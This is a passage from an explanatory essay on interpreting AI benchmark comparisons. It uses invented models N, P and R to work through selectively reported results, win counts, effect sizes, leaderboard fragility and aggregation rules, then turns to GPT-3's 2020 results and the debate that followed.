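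A reader can identify some of the missing results by comparing N's table with the one that its developer published for P. Suppose P's table, also invented, had eleven rows. Eight of them also appear in N's table. The developer dropped the other three (tool calling, chart reading and factual recall) and added computer use and abstract puzzles. N is first on both of the added rows but on only three of the eight older ones.

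The next place to look is the rival's table. R's developer has its own reasons to print some rows and omit others, so its list isn't neutral either, but a benchmark that appears in several companies' tables and not in N's deserves a question. Suppose R's table includes tool calling and factual recall, and that an independent tester has since run both models on tool calling and found R ahead. The reader's list then looks like this:

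| Benchmark | In P's table | In N's table | In R's table | N against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight older rows | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 ahead, 5 behind |
| Computer use | No | Yes | No | Ahead |
| Abstract puzzles | No | Yes | Yes | Ahead |
| Tool calling | Yes | No | Yes | Behind (independent test) |
| Factual recall | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Chart reading | Yes | No | No | Unknown |

A dropped row can have an innocent explanation, such as the faulty tasks that led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified. A reader can test a stated reason by checking whether the developer applied it to the other rows. If N's developer says it dropped chart reading because the benchmark was saturated, a reader can ask why it kept multilingual questions, which may be just as saturated. Limited computing time can also be a good reason. Dau and colleagues praise researchers who used only 17 datasets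 from their archive and explained that they had picked small ones because their method was slow. Lack of space is a poor excuse, because a developer can put the full results in a spreadsheet online.

Suites that outsiders run on every model are the best source for filling gaps, because the developer doesn't choose the benchmarks. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about private evaluators who hide some or all of their process, and the Arena dispute shows that an outside leaderboard can still let developers choose what to publish. Coverage is also incomplete, with scores in only 31% of the cells in the table that Smola pooled from nine leaderboards.

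Whether the developer fixed the list before seeing any results is the most useful thing to know and the hardest to find out. Dau and colleagues consider it essentially impossible for an outsider to tell whether a subset was chosen fairly. A dated public list, or a set of rows that stays the same from one release to the next, would be good evidence that the list was fixed in advance. A promise is weaker evidence, because people don't always keep it. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers had to pledge informally to test on all of the archive's datasets to get access to it, and some then tested on only a few.

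### When the missing results stay missing

Because benchmark scores are correlated, one could try to estimate the missing scores from the reported ones. Smola does this for models tested on only a few benchmarks, and it works well where many earlier models were tested on the same benchmarks. It works poorly on results gathered from papers and model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. One such collection of 83 models and 49 benchmarks has only 34% of the possible scores, and too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. Also, if N's developer hid the benchmarks on which N did unusually badly, an estimate based on N's other scores will be too high on those benchmarks.

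Working out the best and worst cases is safer. In the example, N is ahead on five of the 13 known benchmarks, behind on six and unknown on two, so it is actually ahead on between five and seven, or 38% to 54%. That range rules out the claim that N beats R on most kinds of task by a wide margin, at least on these 13 benchmarks. It doesn't cover benchmarks that N's developer ran but never mentioned. If there might be ten of those, the range becomes five to 17 out of 23, and we could conclude almost nothing from it.

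Individual rows are more reliable than counts when a developer may have chosen which benchmarks to report. If the conditions were sound, N's 48% on research maths shows what N can do on that benchmark, regardless of what its developer left out. A large lead is also still informative, but a reader should require a wider margin than usual. Among twenty independent comparisons between equally good models, the chance that at least one shows N ahead by more than 1.96 standard errors is about 40%, and a developer choosing by result would report that one. Requiring a margin of about three standard errors brings the chance of any false lead or deficit among the twenty back down to 5%. N's 18-point lead on abstract puzzles is 2.6 standard errors by the simple formula, so it would no longer count as clear unless a question-by-question comparison reduced the standard error.

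## Counting first places and measuring margins

N has the best score on five of the ten benchmarks, so a headline writer could report either five records or five losses. Either count gives N's 18-point lead on abstract puzzles the same weight as its 3-point lead on long documents, and R's 8-point lead on terminal tasks the same weight as its 1-point lead on graduate science.

### How many first places to expect

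The number of first places also depends on how many rivals there are. Suppose five equally good systems take ten benchmarks, and luck on each benchmark decides which of them comes first. Each system then has a one-in-five chance on every row, so its expected number of first places is

$$10 \times \frac{1}{5} = 2$$

Five systems compared on ten rows average two first places each, so losing eight rows is not a sign of weakness. If the luck on each row is independent, any one of these systems has an 11% chance of coming first on none of them. There is also a 57% chance that one of the five will come first on four or more rows and look like the leader. Correlated benchmarks would make the counts more lopsided without changing the average.

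Even the best model can miss first place in most rows when it has many rivals. The table below gives the expected number of first places in ten rows for two systems, assuming the noise in scores follows a bell curve. One system is exactly as good as its rivals, and the other is better than each of them by one standard deviation of that noise.

| Number of rivals | As good as its rivals | Better than all of them |
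|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

The better system has the same advantage over each rival in all three lines, but it ranks first in three quarters of the rows when it has one rival and in only a third when it has nine.

To interpret N's five first places, a reader needs to know how many serious competitors it had. If R was the only one, five is what we would expect if the two models were equally good. If there were four competitors as good as N, N would get five or more first places by luck only about 3% of the time.

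### How long a lead lasts

The lead also changes quickly. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

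Some of these changes were tiny. GPT-5 led for 61 days with an index value of 150.0, then lost the lead to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, at 150.5. The confidence intervals for both run from about 147 to 156 or 157. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top and acknowledges that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also bases the list on current estimates, so the list doesn't always match what people would have seen at the time.

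Even allowing for that, a model can lose first places because of a two-month delay. If N's developer had finished the same model in time to release it before R, N might have been first on all ten rows of the table.

### Five measures for N and R

The margins contain more information than the first places. In the order of the table, N's score minus R's is +4, +10, −1, −2, −8, +5, +18, −7, −1 and +3. Five standard measures can describe these ten differences, and Oh uses three of them to test leaderboards.

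**Mean difference.** The ten differences add up to 21, so N leads by an average of 2.1 points (72.8 to 70.7).

**Win rate.** This is the share of benchmarks on which N scores above R, which is 5 out of 10, or 0.5.

**Standardised effect size.** This measure, also called Cohen's d, divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

$$d = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta} = \frac{2.1}{7.8} \approx 0.27$$

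N's average lead is about a quarter of the typical variation in its margin across benchmarks. By Cohen's convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The **breakdown point** is the smallest share of benchmarks whose removal ends a model's lead in mean score. We find it by removing the benchmarks where the leader's margin is largest, one at a time. Without abstract puzzles, the other nine differences add up to 3, so N is still ahead. Without research maths as well, the remaining eight add up to −7, so R is ahead. That took two removals out of ten, so the breakdown point is 0.2.

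**Wilcoxon signed-rank test.** This tests whether the differences lean towards one model by more than chance would produce. It ranks them by size, ignoring the sign, so that the smallest gets rank 1 and the largest rank 10, and tied differences share the average of their ranks. Then it adds up the ranks separately for each model's wins:

| | Differences | Ranks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N ahead | 3, 4, 5, 10, 18 | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 34 |
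| R ahead | 1, 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 8 | 21 |

The test statistic W is the smaller total, 21. If neither model had an advantage, totals at least this uneven would occur about 56% of the time. With ten benchmarks, W has to be 8 or less to be significant at the usual 5% level, so N's lead is far from significant.

Larger wins could not have changed that. A model that loses five rows out of ten has a W of at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, even if its losses are the five smallest differences in the table. It would have to win at least seven rows to pass. The test also assumes that the ten benchmarks are a fair sample of some larger set, which is doubtful when the developer chose them.

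The problems found earlier could also undermine N's lead in mean score. If N took a corrected version of the research maths benchmark and R took the old one, their scores on it can't be compared and that row should be removed. N's mean lead then falls to 1.2 points, and removing abstract puzzles alone would reverse the order. Including the three benchmarks that the developer dropped could also reverse it. If N trails R by an average of more than 7 points on tool calling, factual recall and chart reading, R has the higher mean over all 13.

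### Ten leaderboards under three tests

Many leads on public leaderboards have problems similar to those with N's lead. Oh examined ten leaderboards, with data up to the end of 2025, to see how often the model with the higher mean score is also better in the ways that people expect. On eight of the leaderboards, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models (190 pairs). The other two had only 14 models (91 pairs).

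Oh calls a comparison fragile if the model with the higher mean fails any of three tests:

- an effect size above 0.2
- a win rate above 0.6
- a breakdown point above 0.2

| Leaderboard | Field | Tasks | Fragile pairs | Pairs with a significant Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Knowledge questions | 57 | 39% | 75% |
| Open VLM | Images and text | 29 | 42% | 64% |
| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 44% | 49% |
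| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, regression | Data tables | 13 | 58% | 38% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Data tables | 8 | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, binary | Data tables | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM, absolute error | Time series | 72 | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM, squared error | Time series | 72 | 75% | 65% |

Across all ten, 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%) are fragile. The language-model leaderboards are among the less fragile, so this figure somewhat overstates the problem for tables like N's.

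The two TSFM rows use the same forecasts from the same models and differ only in their error metric. Squaring the errors gives a few very bad forecasts more influence on the mean, and the share of fragile pairs rises from 62% to 75%. The 72 tasks come from 18 datasets, each forecast at four ranges, so they amount to fewer than 72 independent tests.

On HELM MMLU, fragility was highest near the top of the ranking: 53% of pairs among the top 10 models were fragile, compared with 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. That makes sense because the leading models often have similar scores, and the top two differed by less than a tenth of a point. But Oh points out that a narrow lead can be consistent across tasks, while a wide one can come from a few outliers, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether a pair's ranking is fragile.

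Adding tasks did not reduce the fragility. When Oh sampled 7 of the 57 MMLU subjects, 30% of the pairs were fragile, compared with 35% for 17 subjects, 41% for 27 and 39% for all 57. Oh's explanation is that tasks in the same benchmark resemble each other, so extra ones add little independent evidence.

Another, simpler reason is that the three measures describe how a lead is spread across tasks, so there is no reason for them to improve as the number of tasks grows. Suppose N and R took about 55 benchmarks and showed the same pattern as in the ten, with a mean difference of 2.1 points and a standard deviation of 7.8. A standard test of the mean would now find N's lead significant, because more tasks can show that even a small, uneven lead is real. But the effect size would still be 0.27, the win rate about 0.5 and the breakdown point about 0.2.

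The results for squared error on TSFM fit this explanation. The Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in 65% of the pairs, and 75% of the pairs were fragile, so at least 40% were both significant and fragile.

### Objections to the tests

One objection is that the thresholds are too strict. Oh replies that they are lenient by the standards of earlier work, which recommended a win rate of at least 0.75 before calling one method better than another. Lowering the win-rate threshold to 0.5 leaves between 35% and 75% of pairs fragile, depending on the leaderboard. (Oh also writes that fragility stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards when any one threshold is relaxed, but the paper's own figures contradict this, since four of them are below 50% even at the default thresholds.)

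Oh also argues that the tests detect distinct kinds of failure, but they seem to overlap a lot. On HELM MMLU, 23% of pairs fail on effect size, 34% on win rate and 35% on breakdown point. If no pair failed more than one test, 92% would fail at least one. Only 39% do, so the average fragile pair fails more than two tests. This weakens Oh's reply, but it also weakens the objection, because the high rate doesn't come from adding up three separate ways to fail.

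The thresholds matter in borderline cases. N passes on effect size, with 0.27, and fails on win rate, with 0.5. Its breakdown point is exactly 0.2, which fails under Oh's formula but would pass under the paper's description in words, where only values below 0.2 count as fragile. N's lead is fragile either way because of the win rate. Still, a breakdown point of 0.21 shouldn't be treated as very different from one of 0.19. Oh doesn't propose the tests as requirements for publication.

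Another objection is that mean scores are good enough for practical decisions. An engineer with a deadline has to pick a model, and the one with the highest mean is usually a reasonable choice. Oh accepts that mean scores help identify good models but denies that they justify claims of superiority. Someone who picks a model for chemistry tutoring by its average over 57 subjects may get one that is weak at chemistry.

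Researchers already know all this, but Oh argues that the knowledge hasn't changed how they write. At six major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025, between 20% and 53% of accepted papers mentioned the state of the art in their abstracts, depending on the conference and year. Bold claims help papers get accepted, so an author who tones them down when others don't is at a disadvantage. Oh therefore wants conferences to ask reviewers whether a paper's wording matches its evidence.

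### When aggregation rules disagree

Different ways of combining the same scores can produce different winners. In the running table, N has the higher mean, 72.8 to 70.7, but the two models tie on win rate. R has the higher median, 73.5 to 71, because the size of N's lead on its best rows doesn't affect the median.

Counting first places and averaging scores can also rank models differently on real leaderboards. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) compared 22 models on five tests in *HELM Capabilities*. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest mean score, 0.679, mainly because it did well on a mathematics test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674, but it led two of the five tests, general knowledge and graduate science, so a count of first places would have ranked it first. Palmyra-X-004, from the company Writer, was best at following instructions but ninth by mean score.

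HELM, the Stanford project behind this leaderboard, previously ranked models by mean win rate, the average share of comparisons a model wins against the others. Xu and colleagues explain that HELM switched to the mean score because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models it is compared with, and because tiny changes in score can reverse ranks.

N and R, which tie at five wins each, show how the first problem arises. If we add a model Q that scores between them on the five rows N wins and below both on the other five, N beats Q on all ten rows and R beats Q on only five. N then has 15 wins out of 20 and R has 10, although their scores haven't changed.

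Mean scores avoid this problem, but a task with widely spread scores can dominate the average, as Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. The abstract puzzles task contributes 18 of the 21 points in N's total lead. A mean also counts a point gained on an easy task the same as one gained on a hard task.

Counting first places has its faults, but it can show that many users favour a model that loses most pairwise comparisons. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In another population, every user ranks f fourth. The two populations produce identical results for every pair of models, so the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical method that LMArena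 uses to turn votes into ratings, puts f last in both, even though 40% of users in the first population rank it first.

Tasks could take the place of the voters in this example. A model that comes first on four coding benchmarks and last on six others would be in the same position as f. A ranking by pairwise wins would put it at the bottom, and a programmer might never try it.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that a leaderboard's top *k* models should be locally stable, meaning that no more than 1/*k* of users prefer any single excluded model to all *k*. In the first population, the top three are a, b and c, and 40% of users prefer f to all three. That is more than a third, so the ranking fails this condition. The researchers found violations in experiments built from LMArena data.

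### Diversity and stability

Disagreement between rules is partly unavoidable. Zhang and Hardt treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, and apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. A rule that combines only rankings, from at least three tasks and for at least three models, can't meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
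- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- No single task decides the result on its own.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Win rates violate the last condition, as model Q showed. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two models tie for the lead with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. When a fourth model joins, they have 16 and 19 wins out of 27, although no task has changed its ranking of the original three. (The paper gives the first model 17 wins, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

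The theorem shows that problems are possible but not how large they are. To find out, Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing benchmark collections. Diversity is how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, from 0 if every task gives the same ranking to 1 if the rankings look random. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move under changes that shouldn't matter.

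For leaderboards based on mean scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but doesn't change their order. For leaderboards based on win rates, they started with the top 20% of models and added weaker ones. In both cases, they searched for the changes that would disturb the ranking most.

More diverse collections were more sensitive. Among collections ranked by mean score, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was the share of model pairs that swapped places, and 0.77 when it was the largest move of any one model. Among those ranked by win rate, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

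| Collection | Diversity | Pairs that could swap | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

OpenLLM combines tasks as different as mathematics, science questions and common sense, while the tasks in GLUE are similar to one another. The models on OpenLLM also vary more, because almost anyone could submit one.

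These are worst cases. The search could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers, which is close to deleting the task. With at least half of the answers intact, the share of OpenLLM pairs that could swap fell from 54% to 13%, though one model could still move by 45% of the ranking. *BenchBench* (2024), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, provides software for running both measurements on other collections.

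Shrinking the gaps on a task amounts to giving it less weight. In the running table, R would have a higher mean than N if N's leads on abstract puzzles and research maths shrank to less than a quarter of their size. Shrinking gaps could not put P ahead of N, because N beats P in all ten rows that compare them.

A developer could get a stable ranking by choosing ten benchmarks that test much the same thing, but readers would learn little about the models' other abilities. A varied set measures the models more fully but makes the overall winner less dependable. When results are mixed, the scores on individual benchmarks are therefore usually more useful than any single ranking.

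### Wording that the results permit

Oh recommends saying "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art" when gains are narrow or inconsistent. Readers may still take the milder phrase to mean general superiority, so Oh advises reporting the win rate and effect size with it. The table below applies this advice to N and R.

| Result | Wording it permits | Wording it doesn't permit |
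|---|---|---|
| Best published score on five rows | N holds the record on these five benchmarks, as of this date | N is the state of the art |
| Mean lead of 2.1 points | N has the higher mean score on these ten benchmarks | N is the better model |
| Win rate of 0.5 | N and R each win five | N beats R on most tasks |
| Effect size of 0.27 | N's average lead is small compared with the variation between benchmarks | N is far ahead |
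| Breakdown point of 0.2 | N's lead in mean score depends on abstract puzzles and research maths | N's lead is robust |
| Wilcoxon W of 21 | These results don't establish an overall difference between N and R | N and R are equally good |

The test in the last row covers only ten benchmarks, so it can easily miss a real difference. If N had beaten R on eight benchmarks, with a breakdown point of 0.4 and a significant Wilcoxon test, its developer could fairly write that N outperforms R on most of these benchmarks, but would still need to say how it chose them.

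## Comparing the model with earlier models on the same tests

N and its best rival, R, are too close to separate overall, but N could still be a large advance on earlier models. Comparing N with those models supports a trend claim only if they were all run on the same tests under the same conditions. Otherwise, a higher score might come from easier questions or better tools.

The models also have to differ in date or size. Comparing models from different dates shows the combined effect of everything developers changed in between, including data, training methods and computing power. Comparing models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes isolates the effect of size, which researchers usually measure in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

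### N against its predecessor

N scores above P on all ten benchmarks, by 17.6 points on average. Its average lead over R was 2.1 points.

A sign test treats each row as a coin toss between two equally good models. The probability that either of them wins all ten is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.002$$

The rows are correlated, so this overstates the evidence. If the rows came in five pairs, and both rows in a pair always had the same winner, the probability would be about 0.06.

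The individual rows are more convincing. On the six rows with task counts used earlier, N beats P by more than two standard errors, from 2.1 on graduate science to 8.3 on the expert exam. Against R, at most three of those rows showed a clear difference, and on one of those three N scored lower. But N may have fallen behind P on the benchmarks the developer dropped.

### Converting scores to log-odds

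Averaging points treats a rise from 50% to 52% the same as one from 96% to 98%, although the second halves the number of failures. Log-odds correct for this. If a model solves a share $p$ of the tasks, its odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, or log-odds of 0, and a score of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39. The gain from one model to another is the difference between their log-odds. On contest maths, N scored 94% (log-odds of 2.75) and P scored 78% (1.27), so the gain is about 1.49, calculated from the unrounded log-odds.

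| Benchmark | N minus P, points | N minus P, log-odds | N minus R, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | +16 | +1.49 | +0.55 |
| Research maths | +28 | +1.31 | +0.41 |
| Graduate science | +7 | +0.66 | −0.13 |
| Code repair | +11 | +0.57 | −0.13 |
| Terminal tasks | +17 | +0.69 | −0.34 |
| Computer use | +22 | +0.90 | +0.21 |
| Abstract puzzles | +45 | +2.05 | +0.73 |
| Expert exam | +13 | +0.52 | −0.29 |
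| Multilingual questions | +2 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| Long documents | +15 | +0.92 | +0.23 |
| Mean | +17.6 | +0.93 | +0.11 |

The difference of 0.93 between N and P means that N's odds of solving a task are typically about 2.5 times P's. The difference of 0.11 between N and R means that N's odds are typically only about 12% higher than R's. N does better than its predecessor, P, on every row, but its results against its rival, R, are mixed.

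R also beats P on every row, by an average of 15.5 points. The table therefore shows two models at roughly the same level, both well above an older one.

In this example, the gain over P is about eight times the lead over R in both points and log-odds. The two measures can rank individual rows differently, though. For example, the gain on contest maths is smaller than the gain on research maths in points but larger in log-odds, because N eliminated almost three quarters of P's failures on contest maths.

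Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, and they exaggerate small differences near either end. The formula also does not correct for guessing, which matters when a model scores close to chance on a multiple-choice test. A gain of 0.5 on one benchmark may not represent the same improvement as 0.5 on another, so putting different benchmarks on one scale takes a further step.

### GPT-3 in 2020

GPT-3 had the same combination of results as N. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 as a language model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Most benchmark records at the time belonged to fine-tuned models, which researchers had trained further on thousands of examples of the task. GPT-3 had no such training. In the few-shot setting, it saw only a small number of worked examples in its prompt, typically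 10 to 100.

GPT-3 set records on some benchmarks. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4%, against an earlier record of 68.0%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 71.2%, against 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look things up. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, it scored 82.8%, against an earlier record of 79.4%. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" marks the PIQA result as possibly inflated because some of the test's source material was in the training data.

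On other tests, GPT-3 scored below the record. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a text, it scored 79.3%, against a record of 85.6%. It averaged 71.8% on SuperGLUE, against a record of 89.0%. In WiC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, no better than guessing, against a record of 76.1%.

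Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was often weak at comparing two pieces of text. It also did badly on ANLI, where a model judges whether one statement follows from another. They suggested that this might be because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and that a model that used context in both directions might do better.

### The same tests at eight sizes

The paper's second comparison used only models that Brown and colleagues had trained themselves. The eight models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens and ran the same tests on all eight. The table shows few-shot scores for four of the models.

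| Benchmark | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion (GPT-3) | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| SuperGLUE | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| RACE (high-school reading) | 34.3 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 48.3 |
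| WiC | 49.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 55.3 | 76.1 |

The SuperGLUE and WiC scores in this table come from a development set, which is why GPT-3's differ from the test scores given above.

GPT-3 beat the record holders on some benchmarks and lost to them on others. In the few-shot setting, however, it scored higher than the next largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, on every benchmark in the paper's full results except two, where they tied. Some of these gains were tiny, such as 0.1 points on a reading task called ReCoRD.

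The paper also averages scores on 42 benchmarks at each model size. The average rises steadily with size when the models see no examples, and faster when they see many. Brown and colleagues warn that this curve is only a rough impression, not a rigorous benchmark.

### The argument over GPT-3

People who accepted these numbers drew very different conclusions. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, Nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger with experience in machine learning, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 was OpenAI's previous model, with 1.5 billion parameters. On this view, GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed that making such models much larger worked, but everyone knew that by 2020, and GPT-3 only showed it again with bigger numbers.

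Nostalgebraist also found the few-shot results weak. On SuperGLUE, one example helped, but adding more made little difference. The arithmetic tests were hard to interpret, because a model that had already learned addition in training shouldn't need 50 examples of it. Nostalgebraist found it far more interesting to test whether GPT-3 could use an invented word after one definition, but the researchers had tried this only six times.

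In the comments, Nostalgebraist sorted the disappointing results into two groups. On WiC, ANLI, OpenBookQA (science questions) and most reading tests, scores seemed to have stopped rising with model size, well below the fine-tuned record. Nostalgebraist mistakenly included PIQA in this group, though GPT-3 had beaten the record there. On other tests, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), the results were too noisy to show a trend. These differences don't show in the average over 42 benchmarks.

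Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, thought the important point was that a test had confirmed the GPT-2 paper's implied prediction that larger models would become more capable and more general. One commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from 60% to 90%, but their probability of some sort of transformative AI within five years rose only from about 20% to 30%.

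Another commenter, dxu, asked how Nostalgebraist could tell a task that models of this design would never master from one that only needed a larger model. The curves alone couldn't distinguish the two. Dxu listed eight tasks, including arithmetic, ANLI and a reading test called SQuAD, on which scores had stayed flat or noisy and then risen sharply, but Nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw noise.

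The paper's figures suggest that each was right about some of the tasks. Few-shot accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8.4% at 13 billion parameters to 80.4% at 175 billion. The test had 2,000 problems, so the rise can't be noise. On ANLI round 3, Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation of a score at 1.2 points, so the rise from 34.5% to 40.2% is about 3.4 standard errors of the difference. The SQuAD results look more like noise, since the score jumped from 45 to 59 between two sizes and then fell to 56 at the next.

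Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, was much more impressed. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he conceded that GPT-3 did not set a record on every task, but thought this was the wrong thing to look at. He had expected the benefits of size to shrink by about 100 billion parameters, and they hadn't. He proposed scaling to trillions of parameters, and guessed from the graphs that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, would be solved by 10 trillion. He also thought that standard benchmarks largely missed what was new about GPT-3, such as the range and quality of its writing.

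Gwern's main evidence that the curves were "not bending" was the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. According to the formula he takes from the GPT-3 paper, each tenfold increase in training computation cuts the loss by about 10%, and this pattern continued through GPT-3. Benchmark scores improved less regularly. In log-odds, going from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters added 0.71 on HellaSwag and 1.05 on TriviaQA. Going from 13 to 175 billion, a slightly larger proportional increase, added only 0.43 and 0.60. On SuperGLUE, both increases added 0.30. So the loss could follow its trend while progress on some benchmarks slowed.

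Nostalgebraist agreed that the results showed that "existing trends continue up to 175B", but the two sides disagreed about how much this mattered and whether the trend would extend to tasks where results were weak. They also disagreed about usefulness, as Nostalgebraist expected people to keep preferring fine-tuning because a few days of preparing training data usually gave better results than prompting.

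### What later models did on the weak tasks

Within three years, researchers had evidence on whether larger models would improve where GPT-3 had failed. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) compares Falcon-180B, a model only slightly larger than GPT-3, with Google's PaLM and PaLM 2 in a setup close to the one used for GPT-3. The table lists these scores beside GPT-3's, all with one example in the prompt.

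| Benchmark | GPT-3 (2020) | PaLM (2022) | PaLM 2 Large (2023) | Falcon-180B (2023) | Fine-tuned record in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 48.6 | 63.2 | 66.8 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 35.1 | 52.3 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 48.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 85.6 |
| RACE (high-school reading) | 45.9 | 52.1 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 90.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 58.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 | 64.2 | 87.2 |

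WiC is the clearest test of the disagreement, because Brown and colleagues had suspected a flaw in GPT-3's design. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 and Chinchilla, a later model trained with a similar amount of computation, both stayed at chance when given one example. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, rose above chance without the design changes that Brown and colleagues had suggested. On ANLI round 3, PaLM passed the 2020 record for fine-tuned models.

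These results favour dxu's second hypothesis, and Kokotajlo's and Gwern's optimism, over the view that the curves for WiC and ANLI had permanently flattened. But progress was uneven. None of the three later models reached the 2020 record on WiC, and all scored far below the 2020 record on RACE. Wei and colleagues also point to dozens of tasks in one large collection on which neither the largest GPT-3 nor PaLM did better than chance.

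Factors other than size also helped. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* notes that PaLM 2 was trained on a mixture of objectives, which may have raised its scores. It also reports that Falcon-40B scored higher than GPT-3 on average over six tasks, with less than a quarter of the parameters and less training computation. On WinoGrande, Falcon-180B scored 87.1% with five examples, above the 2020 record of 84.6% but below the human score of 94%. Gwern had expected that benchmark to require a far larger model.

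*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) also gave some support to Nostalgebraist's confidence in fine-tuning. It tested FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model given extra training on tasks written as instructions. FLAN scored 47.0% on ANLI round 3 with no examples in its prompt, while the larger GPT-3 scored 34.5% with no examples and 40.2% with 50. Some of GPT-3's weakness therefore came from how it was trained and prompted, and a better method could fix that part without a larger model.

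In a later review of the post, Nostalgebraist wrote that it "holds up well in hindsight". That is fair for its complaints about what the paper's experiments had shown. But the steady gains across model sizes were a more useful guide to where such models were heading than the list of tasks on which GPT-3 trailed.

### Changes in the prompt

A gain between two models can depend almost entirely on the harness. The Falcon researchers tested their models on multiple-choice questions in two formats. In one, the prompt contains only the question, and the software checks which answer the model considers most probable. In the other, the prompt also lists the possible answers. The results on OpenBookQA, with no worked examples, were:

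| Prompt | Falcon-7B | Falcon-180B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers not listed | 44.6 | 47.6 | 3.0 |
| Answers listed | 24.4 | 76.4 | 52.0 |

With the same questions, the gain from the small model to the large one is 3 points when the answers aren't listed and 52 when they are. Listing the answers lowered the small model's score to about the level of guessing and raised the large model's. If each model gets the format in which it scores higher, the gain is 31.8 points.

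This may also explain why OpenBookQA scores hardly moved from GPT-3 to PaLM 2, since the prompts in those tests did not list the answer choices. The prompt can keep scores flat even when models improve. A commenter on Nostalgebraist's post made a similar point about WiC, reporting that someone had closed half of GPT-3's gap on that test just by rewriting the prompt.

Copying P's score from an old table is therefore risky, and the developer should rerun P in the new harness. If the developer tuned that harness to N, it should also report P's score in the older harness, because the new one may lower P's score.

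### More computation per question

A newer model may also score higher because it uses more computation on each question. GPT-3 got 34.2% of three-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with fifty. Longer prompts take more computation to process, so the same model scored higher when it used more computation per question.

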